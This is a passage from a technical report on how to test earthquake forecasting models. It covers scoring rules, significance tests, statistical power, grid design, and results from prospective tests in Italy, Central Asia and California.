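Checking a model's calibration is more useful to the agency than a pass or fail, because it helps show which forecasts need correcting. If a model is well calibrated, the cells and days for which it forecasts 0.7 earthquakes will have 0.7 on average. Few forecasts are exactly 0.7, so Brehmer and colleagues sort all the forecasts by size and merge neighboring ones until the average observed counts never fall as the forecasts rise. Suppose forecasts of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 preceded counts of 0, 1, 0 and 2. The middle two counts are out of order, so the method averages them, and the corrected forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 2. With thousands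 of forecasts, a plot of the corrected values against the originals shows whether a model's forecasts are too high or too low, and over what range. Several of the five Italian models that Brehmer and colleagues examined were poorly calibrated.

### Whether a gain is more than luck

An information gain of 0.316 from five earthquakes could easily be luck. CSEP's usual check is a paired t-test, so called because both models forecast the same earthquakes. For each earthquake, the tester takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two forecasts for its cell. If the standard deviation of these logarithms is $s$, the 95% interval for the gain is

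$$I\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt N}$$

where $t$ is a number from standard tables, close to 2 for large samples and 2.78 for five earthquakes. In the three-cell example, the four earthquakes in cell A each have a logarithm of 0.693, and the one in cell B has −0.693. Their standard deviation is 0.62, and the interval runs from −0.45 to 1.09. It includes zero, so the five earthquakes can't show which model is better.

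Brehmer and colleagues object that the t-test finds differences too often, because it calculates $s$ only from cells that had earthquakes and treats the earthquakes as independent. To demonstrate this, they created two artificial forecasters and each day randomly gave one the forecast of a real Italian model and the other the forecast of a second model. Neither forecaster had any advantage, so a sound test at the 10% level should have found a difference in about 40 of 400 trials. The t-test found a difference in 186 trials. The forecasts covered overlapping weeks, but removing the overlap by using only Monday forecasts did not reduce the errors, and the test found a difference in 212 trials.

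They recommend the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists developed for comparing forecasts. It compares the two models' total scores for each day, including days without earthquakes:

$$z=\sqrt T\;\frac{\bar S_1-\bar S_2}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here $T$ is the number of days, $\bar S_1$ and $\bar S_2$ are the average daily scores, and $\hat\sigma$ measures how much the daily difference varies, allowing for similarity between nearby days. This test gave about the right number of false alarms. The t-test had found a significant difference between every pair of the five Italian models, but the Diebold–Mariano test found none for three of the ten pairs, including the pair of the two best models.

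The objection matters for QuakeGen because a single mainshock can have thousands of aftershocks. If the fault's direction makes QuakeGen's map better than its rival's, QuakeGen will score better on nearly all of those aftershocks for the same reason. The agency should compare the two forecasts using one score per mainshock. Eighty mainshocks would then count as 80 observations, far fewer than the low thousands that Brehmer and colleagues consider typically enough for the theory behind their test to apply.

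### Proper scoring rules

Some scores reward forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of an earthquake, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if an earthquake occurs and 0 if not. Stating 30% gives an expected penalty of $0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.3=0.42$. Stating zero gives an expected penalty of 0.3, so the forecaster can expect a better score by understating the risk.

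A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Its expected value is best when forecasters state what they believe, and if the rule is strictly proper, any other statement does worse. The two most common examples for yes-or-no events are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If $p$ is the stated probability and $x$ is the outcome, the Brier penalty is $(p-x)^2$. When the true probability is $q$, its expected value is

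$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. The logarithmic penalty is $-\ln p$ if the event occurs and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't, and its expected value is also lowest at $p=q$. The log-likelihood of a gridded forecast is a logarithmic score for counts. Unlike AUC, these scores penalize probabilities that are too high or too low overall.

Earthquake testers have used an improper score, the parimutuel gambling score, without realizing it. Every model bets on each cell, splitting its stake between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to its probabilities, and the models that put more than the average on the actual outcome win money from the rest. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that this score is improper with three or more models. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and three models forecast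 0, 0.001 and 0.003. By the paper's formula, the model that forecasts 0 can expect to win four times as much as the one that forecasts the true probability. A model's score should depend only on its own forecast and the outcome, but here the 0.003 forecast pulls the average above the true probability and makes low bets profitable.

Two proper scores can rank the same models differently. Brehmer and colleagues scored the five Italian models with the log-likelihood and with squared error, the Brier score's counterpart for counts. An average of three models came first on the log-likelihood, but one of those three came first on squared error. They attribute the difference to the decisions that each score emphasizes. Suppose an inspection costs $1,000 and would save $1 million if an earthquake struck. The inspection is worth doing whenever the expected number of earthquakes exceeds 0.001. Squared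 error gives equal weight to all such thresholds, while the log-likelihood gives more weight to low ones. Since damaging earthquakes are rare and precautions are often cheap compared with the damage, the log-likelihood is the better choice for the agency.

### An earthquake where the forecast was zero

If a model gives an event zero probability and the event occurs, the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty, $-\ln 0$. In the three-cell example, if the new model had forecast zero for cell C and one earthquake had struck there, its log-likelihood would have been minus infinity, and no later success could have made up for it.

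In January 1968 an earthquake of local magnitude 6.39 struck the Belice valley in western Sicily and killed several hundred people. The reference model for Italy's seismic hazard gives zero probability to any earthquake above 6.25 in that grid cell, so it scored minus infinity when testers ran it on the years 1967 to 1976. The maximum may have been too low. But *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* notes that the modelers had also calibrated the model on a different magnitude scale, so the score may partly result from that mismatch.

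A very small forecast rate can lower a score nearly as much. Two other Italian models gave about half of the map's cells a rate of roughly $10^{-8}$, where an even spread would have given about $10^{-3}$. From 1998 to 2002, seven of the ten earthquakes struck cells where these models had forecast a higher rate than the even spread did. But one struck a cell with a rate of roughly $10^{-8}$, which lowered both models' scores by about $\ln 10^5\approx11.5$ relative to the even spread and made them fail the spatial test.

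The Brier score never exceeds 1, but it is too lenient on forecasts that call a rare event impossible. By one estimate, the chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster was around 0.001. When the earthquake came, a model that had stated 0.001 would have received a Brier penalty of 0.998, and a model that had stated zero would have received 1. Their expected penalties also barely differ. When the true probability is 0.001, a forecast of zero has a lower expected penalty than any forecast above 0.002. Serafini and colleagues suggest using the logarithmic score where overconfidence could lead to deaths and the Brier score where it is less dangerous.

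For earthquakes the severity of the logarithmic score seems right, because nobody knows enough to call one impossible in a seismic region. Modelers can protect themselves by mixing in a little of the reference forecast:

$$\lambda_i=0.99\,\lambda_i^{\text{model}}+0.01\,\lambda_i^{\text{ref}}$$

The model's score can then fall at most $\ln100\approx4.6$ below the reference's on any earthquake, apart from the difference in totals, and the mixing lowers the score by at most about 0.01 on each earthquake the model forecasts well. QuakeGen would need something like this because a cell that stays empty in all 100 futures has an average of zero. Zhu would have to add it before the test.

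### Giving large earthquakes more weight

The log-likelihood adds one term for each earthquake, whatever its size. With a Gutenberg–Richter $b$ of 1, there are about 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more for each one of magnitude 7 or more. Suppose a model gains 0.05 over its reference on each of 1,000 small earthquakes, but forecasts only a hundredth of the reference's rate at the place where a magnitude 7 strikes. It gains 50 on the small earthquakes and loses 4.6 ($\ln 100$) on the large one, so it scores well above the reference despite doing much worse on the most dangerous earthquake.

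Schoenberg and Schorlemmer, in *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, argue that such scores measure the wrong thing. ETAS does well on them, but most versions draw each earthquake's magnitude independently of what came before, so they offer no information about when a large earthquake is more likely relative to small ones. They propose a ratio, $Q$:

$$Q=\frac{\text{average forecast rate at the largest 5\% of earthquakes}}{\text{average forecast rate over the whole region and period}}$$

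A forecast that is the same everywhere has a $Q$ of about 1, and a higher $Q$ means the model concentrated its forecast where the largest earthquakes struck.

$Q$ is easy to understand, but it isn't a proper score. Suppose the next large earthquake has a 60% chance of striking one cell and a 40% chance of striking a second cell of equal size. A model that divides its forecast 60–40 has an expected $Q$ of $(0.6^2+0.4^2)/0.5=1.04$. A model that puts its whole forecast in the first cell has a higher expected $Q$, $0.6/0.5=1.2$, even though it gives the second cell no chance of an earthquake. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer suggest using the number test alongside $Q$ to check the overall rate, but both models here forecast the same total, so that test would not show that the second model is overconfident.

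A weighted log-likelihood avoids this problem. In slides for a CSEP workshop, Schoenberg (2024) multiplies both parts of the score by the energy that an earthquake of magnitude $m$ releases. For a gridded forecast this amounts to

$$\sum_i 10^{\,4.8+1.5m_i}\left(n_i\ln\lambda_i-\lambda_i\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the magnitude of bin $i$. The weight depends on the bin and not on what happens in it, so the true average still gives the best expected score. If the weight applied only to the earthquakes that occurred, a modeler would do best by exaggerating the rate of large ones.

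Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasts only by extreme outcomes is misleading, because it can favor someone who always predicts disaster. They simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts, when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all 10,000 cases, the good forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

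Even a proper weighting makes the result depend on very few earthquakes. Schoenberg's formula gives one magnitude 7 earthquake as much weight as 31,600 earthquakes of magnitude 4. Among the 40 Californian earthquakes of 2011 to 2020, the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019 would get about 59% of the total weight, so a model could come first because it did well on Ridgecrest alone. A magnitude 6.8 earthquake off the northern coast in 2014 would get another 21%, leaving 20% for the other 38.

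$Q$ has the same weakness. *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025), from SCEC, the research center that started CSEP, describes the use of $Q$ on the next-day Californian forecasts. The largest 5% of earthquakes consisted of three in 2014 and one in 2017. The STEP model had the second-highest $Q$ in 2014 and the lowest in 2017, when the single earthquake was only about magnitude 5.1. SCEC also reports a proof that the variance of $Q$ is "extremely high relative to its mean". The paper's overview rates STEP slightly above ETAS on the weighted measures, but in its detailed results a version of ETAS typically did best. There were too few large earthquakes to put much confidence in either ranking.

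Statisticians disagree about whether weighting helps. Lerch and colleagues argue that the ordinary logarithmic score generally gives more powerful tests. But *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) finds that a proper weighted score can be useful when a forecast is good for the outcomes that matter and poor for the rest. This might well apply to the agency, which could tolerate bad forecasts of magnitude 4 aftershocks if the forecasts of magnitude 6 aftershocks were good.

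The agency could use the ordinary information gain as its main score and calculate a second one for magnitudes of 6 and above. The second score should include every cell and every day, even where no large earthquake occurred, so that forecasters can't improve their scores by exaggerating the chance of one. In California, only five earthquakes from 2011 to 2020 would have counted toward it.

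## How long a test must run

Five earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in ten years are far too few to show which of two good models is better. A test with too little data usually ends without a clear result, which people can easily mistake for evidence that the models are equally good. To avoid this, the agency can calculate before the test begins how many earthquakes the test needs and how long it will take for that many to occur.

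### How many earthquakes are enough

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose a new model's information gain over its reference has a true mean of $I$ per earthquake and a standard deviation of $s$ from one earthquake to the next. If the earthquakes are independent, the average gain over $N$ of them has a standard error of $s/\sqrt N$. A test at the 5% level finds a difference when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

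If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured average would fall short of that threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true gain therefore has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

$$I=(1.96+0.84)\frac{s}{\sqrt N}\qquad\text{so}\qquad N=\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{I}\right)^2$$

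With a gain of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, the test needs 196 earthquakes. The wait depends on how often they occur:

| True gain per earthquake | Earthquakes needed | Wait at 5 a year | Wait at 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 6 years | 8 months |
| 0.2 | 196 | 39 years | 4 years |
| 0.1 | 784 | 157 years | 16 years |

Halving the gain quadruples the time needed to detect it. If the agency ran a five-year test at five earthquakes a year, it would have only 25 earthquakes and a 17% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2. The measured gain would have to be at least 0.39 to count as significant, which is about twice the true value. Short tests therefore miss most modest improvements and overestimate the ones they detect.

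After the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, seismologists tested whether the world's largest earthquakes cluster in time or strike at random. Dimer de Oliveira (2012), in *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*, applied the usual tests to an artificial process that was clustered by design, and argued that large earthquakes are too rare and catalogs too short for the tests to give an unequivocal answer.

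The number of earthquakes needed also depends on how different the models are. Gerstenberger, Rhoades and Zechar (2010), in *How Long Will it Take to Obtain Meaningful Test Results*, assumed that one map of California's earthquakes was true, simulated earthquakes from it, and counted how many the spatial test needed to reject another map 80% of the time. If the USGS hazard map was true, the test needed one earthquake to reject a uniform map and five to reject HKJ, the model based on past small earthquakes. If HKJ was true, it needed 13 to reject the USGS map. Distinguishing the USGS map's magnitude distribution from the catalog's took 14 or 56 earthquakes, depending on which was true.

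These numbers are encouragingly small, but Gerstenberger and colleagues got worse results when they tested HKJ on parts of the real catalog. HKJ passed the number test in most five-year periods but failed it over 20 and 50 years. It also failed the spatial test more often as the periods grew longer, which suggested that its map was slightly wrong in many places. They called these preliminary results "potentially worrying" for five-year tests. In Italy, according to *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, the magnitude test rejected no forecast over periods from 5 to 57 years because the forecasts' magnitude distributions were so similar. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence in a model's favor.

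The agency should fix the length of the test in advance. If it checked the results at ten equally spaced times and stopped at the first significant difference, the chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good models would rise from 5% to about 19%. It can still check the results early if it sets a stricter threshold for each check.

Schorlemmer and colleagues note that a single earthquake can refute a model that gave it zero probability, so detecting this kind of failure requires no minimum sample. Strictly, a long-term forecast can be approved only after the forecast period ends, but waiting 50 years to approve a 50-year model is impractical. They list the minimum length of a useful test among the questions that CSEP still has to answer.

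### How clustering lengthens the wait

The formula assumes independent earthquakes, but a model that forecasts one aftershock well will probably forecast its neighbors well too. If earthquakes come in groups of $m$, and the gains within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the number needed grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the test needs 5.5 times as many earthquakes, 1,078 instead of 196. At 50 earthquakes a year, it would take almost 22 years instead of four.

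The Italian data of Brehmer and colleagues contain a real example. One version of ETAS had a gain of 0.253 per earthquake over another, and their figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.95. By the simple formula, 111 independent earthquakes would give 80% power. Italy had 262 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more during the 15 years, so the data seem ample. CSEP's t-test put the gain at 11.4 standard errors from zero, partly because it counted each earthquake seven times in overlapping weekly forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test, which allows for overlap and clustering, put it at only 1.56, with a one-sided probability of 6% that chance alone would produce such a gain. If the gain and the pattern of earthquakes stayed the same, reaching 2.8 standard errors would take about

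$$15.1\times\left(\frac{2.8}{1.56}\right)^2\approx49\text{ years}$$

If the agency gives QuakeGen one score per mainshock, the smallest gain it could detect from 80 mainshocks with 80% power is $2.8/\sqrt{80}\approx0.31$ times the standard deviation of the scores. The agency can estimate that standard deviation from the mainshocks of 2024 and 2025, since a pseudo-prospective test is good enough for planning.

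### Ways to shorten the wait

A tester can learn more from each year of testing by counting smaller earthquakes, covering more of the world or using fewer cells, but each of these changes makes the result depend on another assumption.

| Change to the test | Advantage | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count smaller earthquakes | About ten times as many for each unit of magnitude | Skill with small earthquakes carries over to large ones |
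| Pool regions worldwide | More large earthquakes each year | The model works about equally well everywhere |
| Use larger cells | More earthquakes in each cell | Location within a cell doesn't matter |
| Fit the cells to past earthquakes | Fewer empty cells, with detail kept in active areas | Quiet areas will stay quiet enough not to need detail |

Lowering the magnitude threshold by one unit could shorten the 39-year test to four years. This relies on the assumption that large earthquakes follow the same rules as small ones, which Schoenberg and Schorlemmer call one of the key philosophical issues in seismology. If the assumption holds, there is already plenty of data, but if not, it may take centuries to learn to forecast large earthquakes. They think the assumption is likely to be right, but they also give a reason for doubt, which is that a small earthquake is practically a point, while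 a large one can break hundreds of kilometers of fault.

Even if small and large earthquakes follow the same rules, a model can learn those rules badly from small ones. Han, Mizrahi and Wiemer (2024) warn in *The Effect of Data Limitations on Earthquake Forecasting Model Selection* that when large earthquakes are rare in both the training and test data, models and tests can overfit to small ones. The resulting forecasts may predict too few aftershocks after a large earthquake and understate the chance of an even larger one. Small earthquakes also include more aftershocks, so ten times as many events provide less than ten times as much information. If the magnitude threshold is set below the magnitude of completeness, the test will measure changes in the instruments.

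Pooling earthquakes worldwide allows a test to focus on large ones. Eberhard, Zechar and Wiemer (2012), in *A prospective earthquake forecast experiment in the western Pacific*, counted 95 shallow earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in their region in 2009 and 139 in 2010. The region covers only 13% of the Earth's surface, yet it produced more than 196 such earthquakes in two years. Earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more occur about 17 times a year worldwide, so it would take between 11 and 12 years to record 196 of them.

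The drawback of pooling results across the western Pacific is that a model could score well overall while doing badly in the agency's own territory. The region includes both Japan's subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another, and New Zealand's faults, where the two sides slip past each other. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer still think tests should generally be global, because only the whole world provides enough large earthquakes. A global test is probably the agency's only practical way to find out soon whether QuakeGen works after large earthquakes, but the agency would have to treat any conclusion about its own region as provisional.

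### Six million cells

Expanding a test region without enlarging its cells can make the test nearly useless. CSEP's global grid uses the same 0.1-degree squares as its Californian grid, so it has 6.48 million cells. In *Multi-Resolution Grids in Earthquake Forecasting*, Asim, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2023) placed 37 years of earthquakes of magnitude 5.15 or more on this grid. There were 28,465 earthquakes, and more than 99% of the cells were empty.

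A map of the world's earthquakes shows that a uniform forecast is wrong, but on a grid of millions of cells, the spatial test has particular trouble rejecting one. The forecast can fail only if several earthquakes share a cell, which rarely happens. Asim, Hainzl and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Statistical power of spatial earthquake forecast tests* that the test would need more than 32,000 earthquakes to reject a uniform forecast reliably. Collecting that many of magnitude 5.95 and above would take about 300 years.

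A grid called a Quadtree has small squares where earthquakes are common and large ones where they are rare. A program makes it by dividing a map of the world into four squares, then repeatedly dividing any square with many past earthquakes into four more. On such a grid, the spatial test reached its maximum power against the uniform forecast with only eight earthquakes.

Eight earthquakes would not be enough to choose between two good models, because a uniform forecast is the easiest rival to reject. Larger cells also hide some errors, since a forecast that put all its earthquakes at the wrong end of a cell would score as well as one that put them in the right place. A fine grid does not by itself weaken a comparison based on information gain, because the number of cells doesn't appear in the formula for $N$. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer's fear that CSEP has to choose between powerful tests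 that are too coarse to mean much and detailed tests without power therefore seems too pessimistic for comparisons between models.

Aftershock maps can have the same problem as the global grid. In *Towards improving the spatial testability of aftershock forecast models*, Khawaja, Maleki Asayesh and colleagues (2023) simulated aftershocks from a Coulomb forecast, which made that forecast nearly perfect, and tried to distinguish it from one based only on distance. They needed aftershocks in at least 8% of the cells with AUC, or 5% with a score that takes more account of false alarms, so 2,000 cells with aftershocks would be too few on a map of 100,000. They recommend making cells larger with distance from the fault, because fitting the grid to the actual aftershocks would leak the outcome into the test. Even with these improvements, the distance forecast beat the Coulomb forecast on the real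 aftershocks of the 1992 Landers earthquake in California and the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan.

### Six busy weeks in Central Asia

Alim's weekly forecasts for Central Asia show how little one can conclude from a small data set. The map had 17 active cells, each roughly 330 by 250 kilometers, and the first test ran for 144 weeks, which gave 2,448 cell-weeks. Only six of these were busy, meaning they had three or more earthquakes.

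Six busy cell-weeks were enough to reject the ordinary ETAS forecast of 0.72. But if busy cell-weeks are independent, a count of six is compatible with any expected number from about 2.2 to 13. A linear model predicted 4.84. ETAS predicted 4.45 when Alim used the wider negative binomial distribution, and 5.47 when Alim simulated the aftershocks within each week. All three passed, and the test could not rank them. Alim's neural network predicted from 2.0 to 8.6, depending on the random numbers used to start its training.

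The main benchmark for the network was the linear model, which used the same seven measures of recent activity. After Alim corrected each model's overall level, the network's error was 6.6% lower than the linear model's, and the network did better in all five years compared. When the linear model had a constant for each cell, the network's advantage shrank to 3.4% and was no longer significant.

Even that 3.4% came from a single cell-week out of 4,420. One cell had no earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more from 2010 to 2019, so the linear model's constant for it fell without limit, and its forecast stopped only at a floor of one in a billion that Alim had set. Two earthquakes struck the cell in one week of April 2020. The penalty for that week was

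$$2\left[2\ln\frac{2}{10^{-9}}-2\right]\approx81.7$$

while the model's average penalty for the rest of that year was about 0.4. Without that cell-week, the network was 0.7% worse than the linear model. A method that pulled extreme constants back toward the average would have avoided the problem, but Alim did not try one.

The wider version of ETAS also scored close to the network, with a logarithmic score better by 0.0032 per cell-week. The smallest difference that 144 weeks could detect with 80% power was 0.0045, so Alim concludes that the data are too few to say which model is better. That may be slightly too cautious, because the 80% rule is for planning a test, and the Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.043, which is weak evidence for ETAS. Detecting a true difference of 0.0032 with 80% power would take about 285 weeks, or five and a half years. The network did worse than ETAS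 in quiet weeks and better in active ones, which the average difference does not show.

An earlier version of the study had made stronger claims, several of which Alim has withdrawn:

- It reported that the network's error was 8.6% lower than the linear model's, without giving the linear model a constant for each cell.
- It reported a 12.5% lower error for cell-weeks with five or more earthquakes. There were only six of these, four of them in one cell.
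- Its main table of results came from a single training run. When Alim repeated the training with five sets of random numbers, five of the table's six effects changed sign.
- It mapped how strongly earthquakes clustered in each cell, but the network's estimates ranked the cells in nearly the opposite order to the real clustering.

None of these errors is unusual, and a reader of the first version could not have spotted most of them from the reported scores. With so few busy weeks, ordinary evaluation choices changed the results as much as the choice of model did.

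### A magnitude 7.0 earthquake outside the training range

Alim's second test covered the 141 weeks from January 2024 to September 2026. The test was blind, but it was not prospective, because Alim fixed the code on 15 September 2026 and the earthquake data ended on 13 September. Alim has not published the predictions written down beforehand, so nobody else can check them. Alim's admission that three of them failed makes the account more believable, but it would have been verifiable if Alim had published a hash of the predictions before downloading the data.

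The result about busy weeks held up. Ordinary ETAS predicted 0.39 busy cell-weeks, but seven occurred. The version with the wider distribution predicted 4.16 and passed again.

The failures came from a magnitude 7.0 earthquake that struck the region on 22 January 2024. One cell had 45 earthquakes in one week and eight the next, while no cell in the training data had more than 22 in a week. One input to the models, the number of earthquakes in the previous 12 weeks, reached 63, but its maximum in training was 35.

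The linear model without cell constants forecast as many as 9,957 earthquakes in one cell-week. Over the whole test, it forecast 167 times as many as occurred. The version with cell constants reached 685. These models take the exponential of the sum of their weighted inputs, so each equal increase in an input multiplies the forecast by the same factor. If every five recent earthquakes doubled the forecast, for example, the 28 beyond the training range would multiply it by about 48. The same formula had worked well enough within the training range to pass the first test.

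ETAS made the opposite mistake. Alim had fitted a separate ETAS model to each cell, and the model for this cell was fitted to only 30 earthquakes from 14 years, the largest of magnitude 6.1. The fitted Omori–Utsu exponent $p$ was 3, the highest value Alim allowed, although it is usually near 1. With $p=3$, the aftershock rate falls about a thousandfold between the first day and the tenth, compared with tenfold when $p=1$. After the week with 45 earthquakes, the model forecast 0.076 earthquakes for the next week, and eight occurred. An ETAS model fitted to the whole region would probably have done better, so this is evidence against fitting ETAS to cells with so few earthquakes, not against ETAS in general.

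The network's average forecast never exceeded 2.1 earthquakes in any cell-week, which was far too low for the aftershocks but much less damaging than a forecast of thousands. One reason may be that its output grows roughly in proportion to large inputs instead of exponentially. Its error over the whole test was 48% lower than that of the linear model with cell constants, although Alim had predicted a difference of no more than 3%. Alim had also expected ETAS to forecast between 70% and 130% of the total number of earthquakes, but it forecast 64%. Finally, Alim had predicted that ETAS with simulated aftershocks would forecast too many earthquakes in total, but it forecast 20% too few.

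From May 2024 onward, the models' errors were all within about 6% of one another, and ordinary ETAS had the lowest. The first four months therefore decided the comparison. The test ran for 141 weeks but included only one earthquake that pushed the inputs so far beyond the training range, and the models might rank differently after the next one. The formula for $N$ doesn't account for this, because it is valid only if future gains vary about as much as past ones.

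Alim could have found the worst failure before the test began by entering 63 recent earthquakes into the linear model, which would have produced an absurd forecast. The agency could do the same with QuakeGen by giving it simulated early aftershocks of a magnitude 9 earthquake and checking whether the number and spread of the aftershocks it forecasts are physically plausible. This check works for an opaque model because it requires only the inputs and outputs. It can catch a forecast of 10,000 earthquakes where 50 would be extreme, but the agency still has to wait for a real earthquake of that size to learn whether a plausible forecast is accurate.

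## What prospective earthquake tests have found

Seismologists in California began the first competitive test of forecasts against new earthquakes on 1 January 2006. Groups in Italy, Japan and New Zealand followed. These tests show how models that looked good on old data performed on new earthquakes, which the agency needs to know before it relies on QuakeGen's published scores.

### California's first test

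The Southern California Earthquake Center formed the working group for Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) in 2000. Its five-year test included 17 forecasts, according to *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013). Each forecast gave the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in every square it covered, and nobody could change a forecast after the test began. *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts* (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011) says the test used this magnitude because five years would probably bring at least 20 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, but only about two of magnitude 6 or more.

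The entrants disagreed about which evidence best shows where earthquakes will strike. Some used GPS measurements of how fast the ground is deforming, and others used the rates at which known faults slip. Pattern informatics (PI) was based on places where the rate of small earthquakes had fluctuated strongly. HKJ, named after its modelers Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, used earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more recorded since 1981, without fault or GPS data. It spread each earthquake's contribution to the forecast over the surrounding area, less widely where earthquakes were dense. Earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more are about 1,000 times as common as those of magnitude 5 or more, so HKJ had far more data than a map of past large earthquakes would.

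HKJ was ahead of all the other models at the halfway point, after 12 earthquakes. By the end, there had been 31 earthquakes in 22 squares. Lee and colleagues rescaled each forecast to a total of 22 and compared the resulting rates for those squares. A forecast with no skill would have given each square a rate of 0.0029.

| Forecast | Squares where its rate was the highest | Average rate in the 22 squares | Log-likelihood |
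|---|---|---|---|
| HKJ (small earthquakes) | 4 | 0.0284 | −114 |
| PI (fluctuating activity) | 8 | 0.0245 | −123 |
| Ebel and colleagues (past earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more) | 1 | 0.0151 | −123 |
| Bird and Liu (plate motions, GPS and faults) | 3 | 0.0153 | −126 |
| Wiemer and Schorlemmer (local Gutenberg–Richter fits) | 6 | 0.0266 | −129 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that there is no best way to score such a test, because PI won on the first measure and HKJ on the other two. But the measures don't deserve equal weight. The first depends on which rivals happen to enter, and the second has the same flaw as $Q$, because a modeler can improve the score by putting the whole forecast into the likeliest squares. The third, the log-likelihood, is the only proper score, and HKJ won on it by a clear margin. Wiemer and Schorlemmer's forecast did well on the first two measures but gave one of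 the squares a rate of 0.00000016, where HKJ gave 0.0023. That square accounts for almost two-thirds of the gap between their log-likelihoods.

HKJ's win is less secure than the count of 31 earthquakes makes it seem, because one small area had a large influence on the ranking. More than half of the 31 were the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010 and 16 others that Lee and colleagues associate with it.

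*Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) scored the old forecasts again on a second period, 2011 to 2015, and added UCERF2, an official model that combines faults, GPS data and past earthquakes according to expert opinion. UCERF2's hazard estimates set Californian building codes and insurance rates, as Schorlemmer and colleagues note. A version of HKJ that forecast only mainshocks did significantly better than UCERF2 on the 29 mainshocks of the whole decade. This result is more impressive because UCERF2's developers finished their model during the first five years and could have known about some of those earthquakes, while HKJ's modelers could not. On the 12 mainshocks of the second period, when the test was prospective for both models, HKJ's lead was not significant.

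HKJ also forecast too many earthquakes in the second period, while UCERF2's total was consistent with the number observed. The agency could therefore reasonably prefer HKJ for deciding where to prepare but still distrust its total.

More data did not reliably improve the method. According to *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009), a version recalibrated with data up to April 2009 would have done worse than the original over the first half of the test. On average, it gave the 12 earthquakes in that period probabilities 17% lower than the original did, even though its modelers had data from after all 12. Twelve earthquakes are too few to show that the new version was worse in general.

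### Hybrid models that lost their advantage

The RELM forecasts used such different evidence that combining them looked promising. In 2014 David Rhoades and colleagues multiplied HKJ's rate in each square by a factor that depended on another model's rate there. With one other model, the hybrid was

$$\lambda_{\text{hybrid}}=\lambda_{\text{HKJ}}\,\exp\!\left(a+b\,[\ln(1+\lambda_{\text{other}})]^{c}\right)$$

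where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted numbers. If the GPS data implied rapid deformation in a square, for example, the hybrid raised HKJ's forecast there, and if they implied very little, it lowered the forecast. The modelers fitted the numbers to the RELM test's own earthquakes, 31 for the whole of California and 22 for the south.

They then submitted 16 hybrids for a prospective test, which Bayona and colleagues scored on the earthquakes of 2011 to 2020. The table gives the information gain per earthquake over HKJ for three of them:

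| Model combined with HKJ | 2006–2010, used for fitting | 2011–2020, prospective |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD (plate motions, GPS and faults) | about 0.25 | −0.42 |
| PI (fluctuating activity) | about 0.25 | −0.71 |
| SHEN (GPS, southern California only) | about 0.5 | −0.68 |

The hybrid with SHEN gave each of the old earthquakes a probability about 1.65 times as high as HKJ did, but gave the new ones about half the probability that HKJ did. Two other hybrids did slightly better than HKJ, but none of the 16 was significantly better.

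The modelers corrected the old gains for overfitting with a version of the Akaike criterion, which subtracts about 0.1 per earthquake for three fitted parameters and 31 earthquakes. This correction was far too small. The criterion treats the earthquakes as independent, but many of them belonged to one cluster, so the data probably contained much less information than 31 independent earthquakes would. The criterion also doesn't account for changes in where earthquakes occur from one period to the next.

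Bayona and colleagues think the fit was unstable because it relied on so few earthquakes. They also point to the effect of multiplication. When SHEN had a low rate in a square, the hybrid usually cut HKJ's rate there, so an earthquake in that square lowered the hybrid's score more than HKJ's. This helps to explain why the hybrid did worse than either of the models in it in the later period, when SHEN alone was only 0.29 behind HKJ. PI's own skill, by contrast, did not last. It was 0.31 behind HKJ from 2006 to 2010 and 3.38 behind in the next ten years, equivalent to a probability 29 times lower for each earthquake.

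Bad luck may also have lowered the scores of models based on faults or GPS, because the decade had no large earthquake on one of California's major known faults. One such earthquake could improve their scores considerably. But the lack of one does not explain why the gains reported for 2006 to 2010 did not last, since those gains were supposed to carry over to ordinary earthquakes too.

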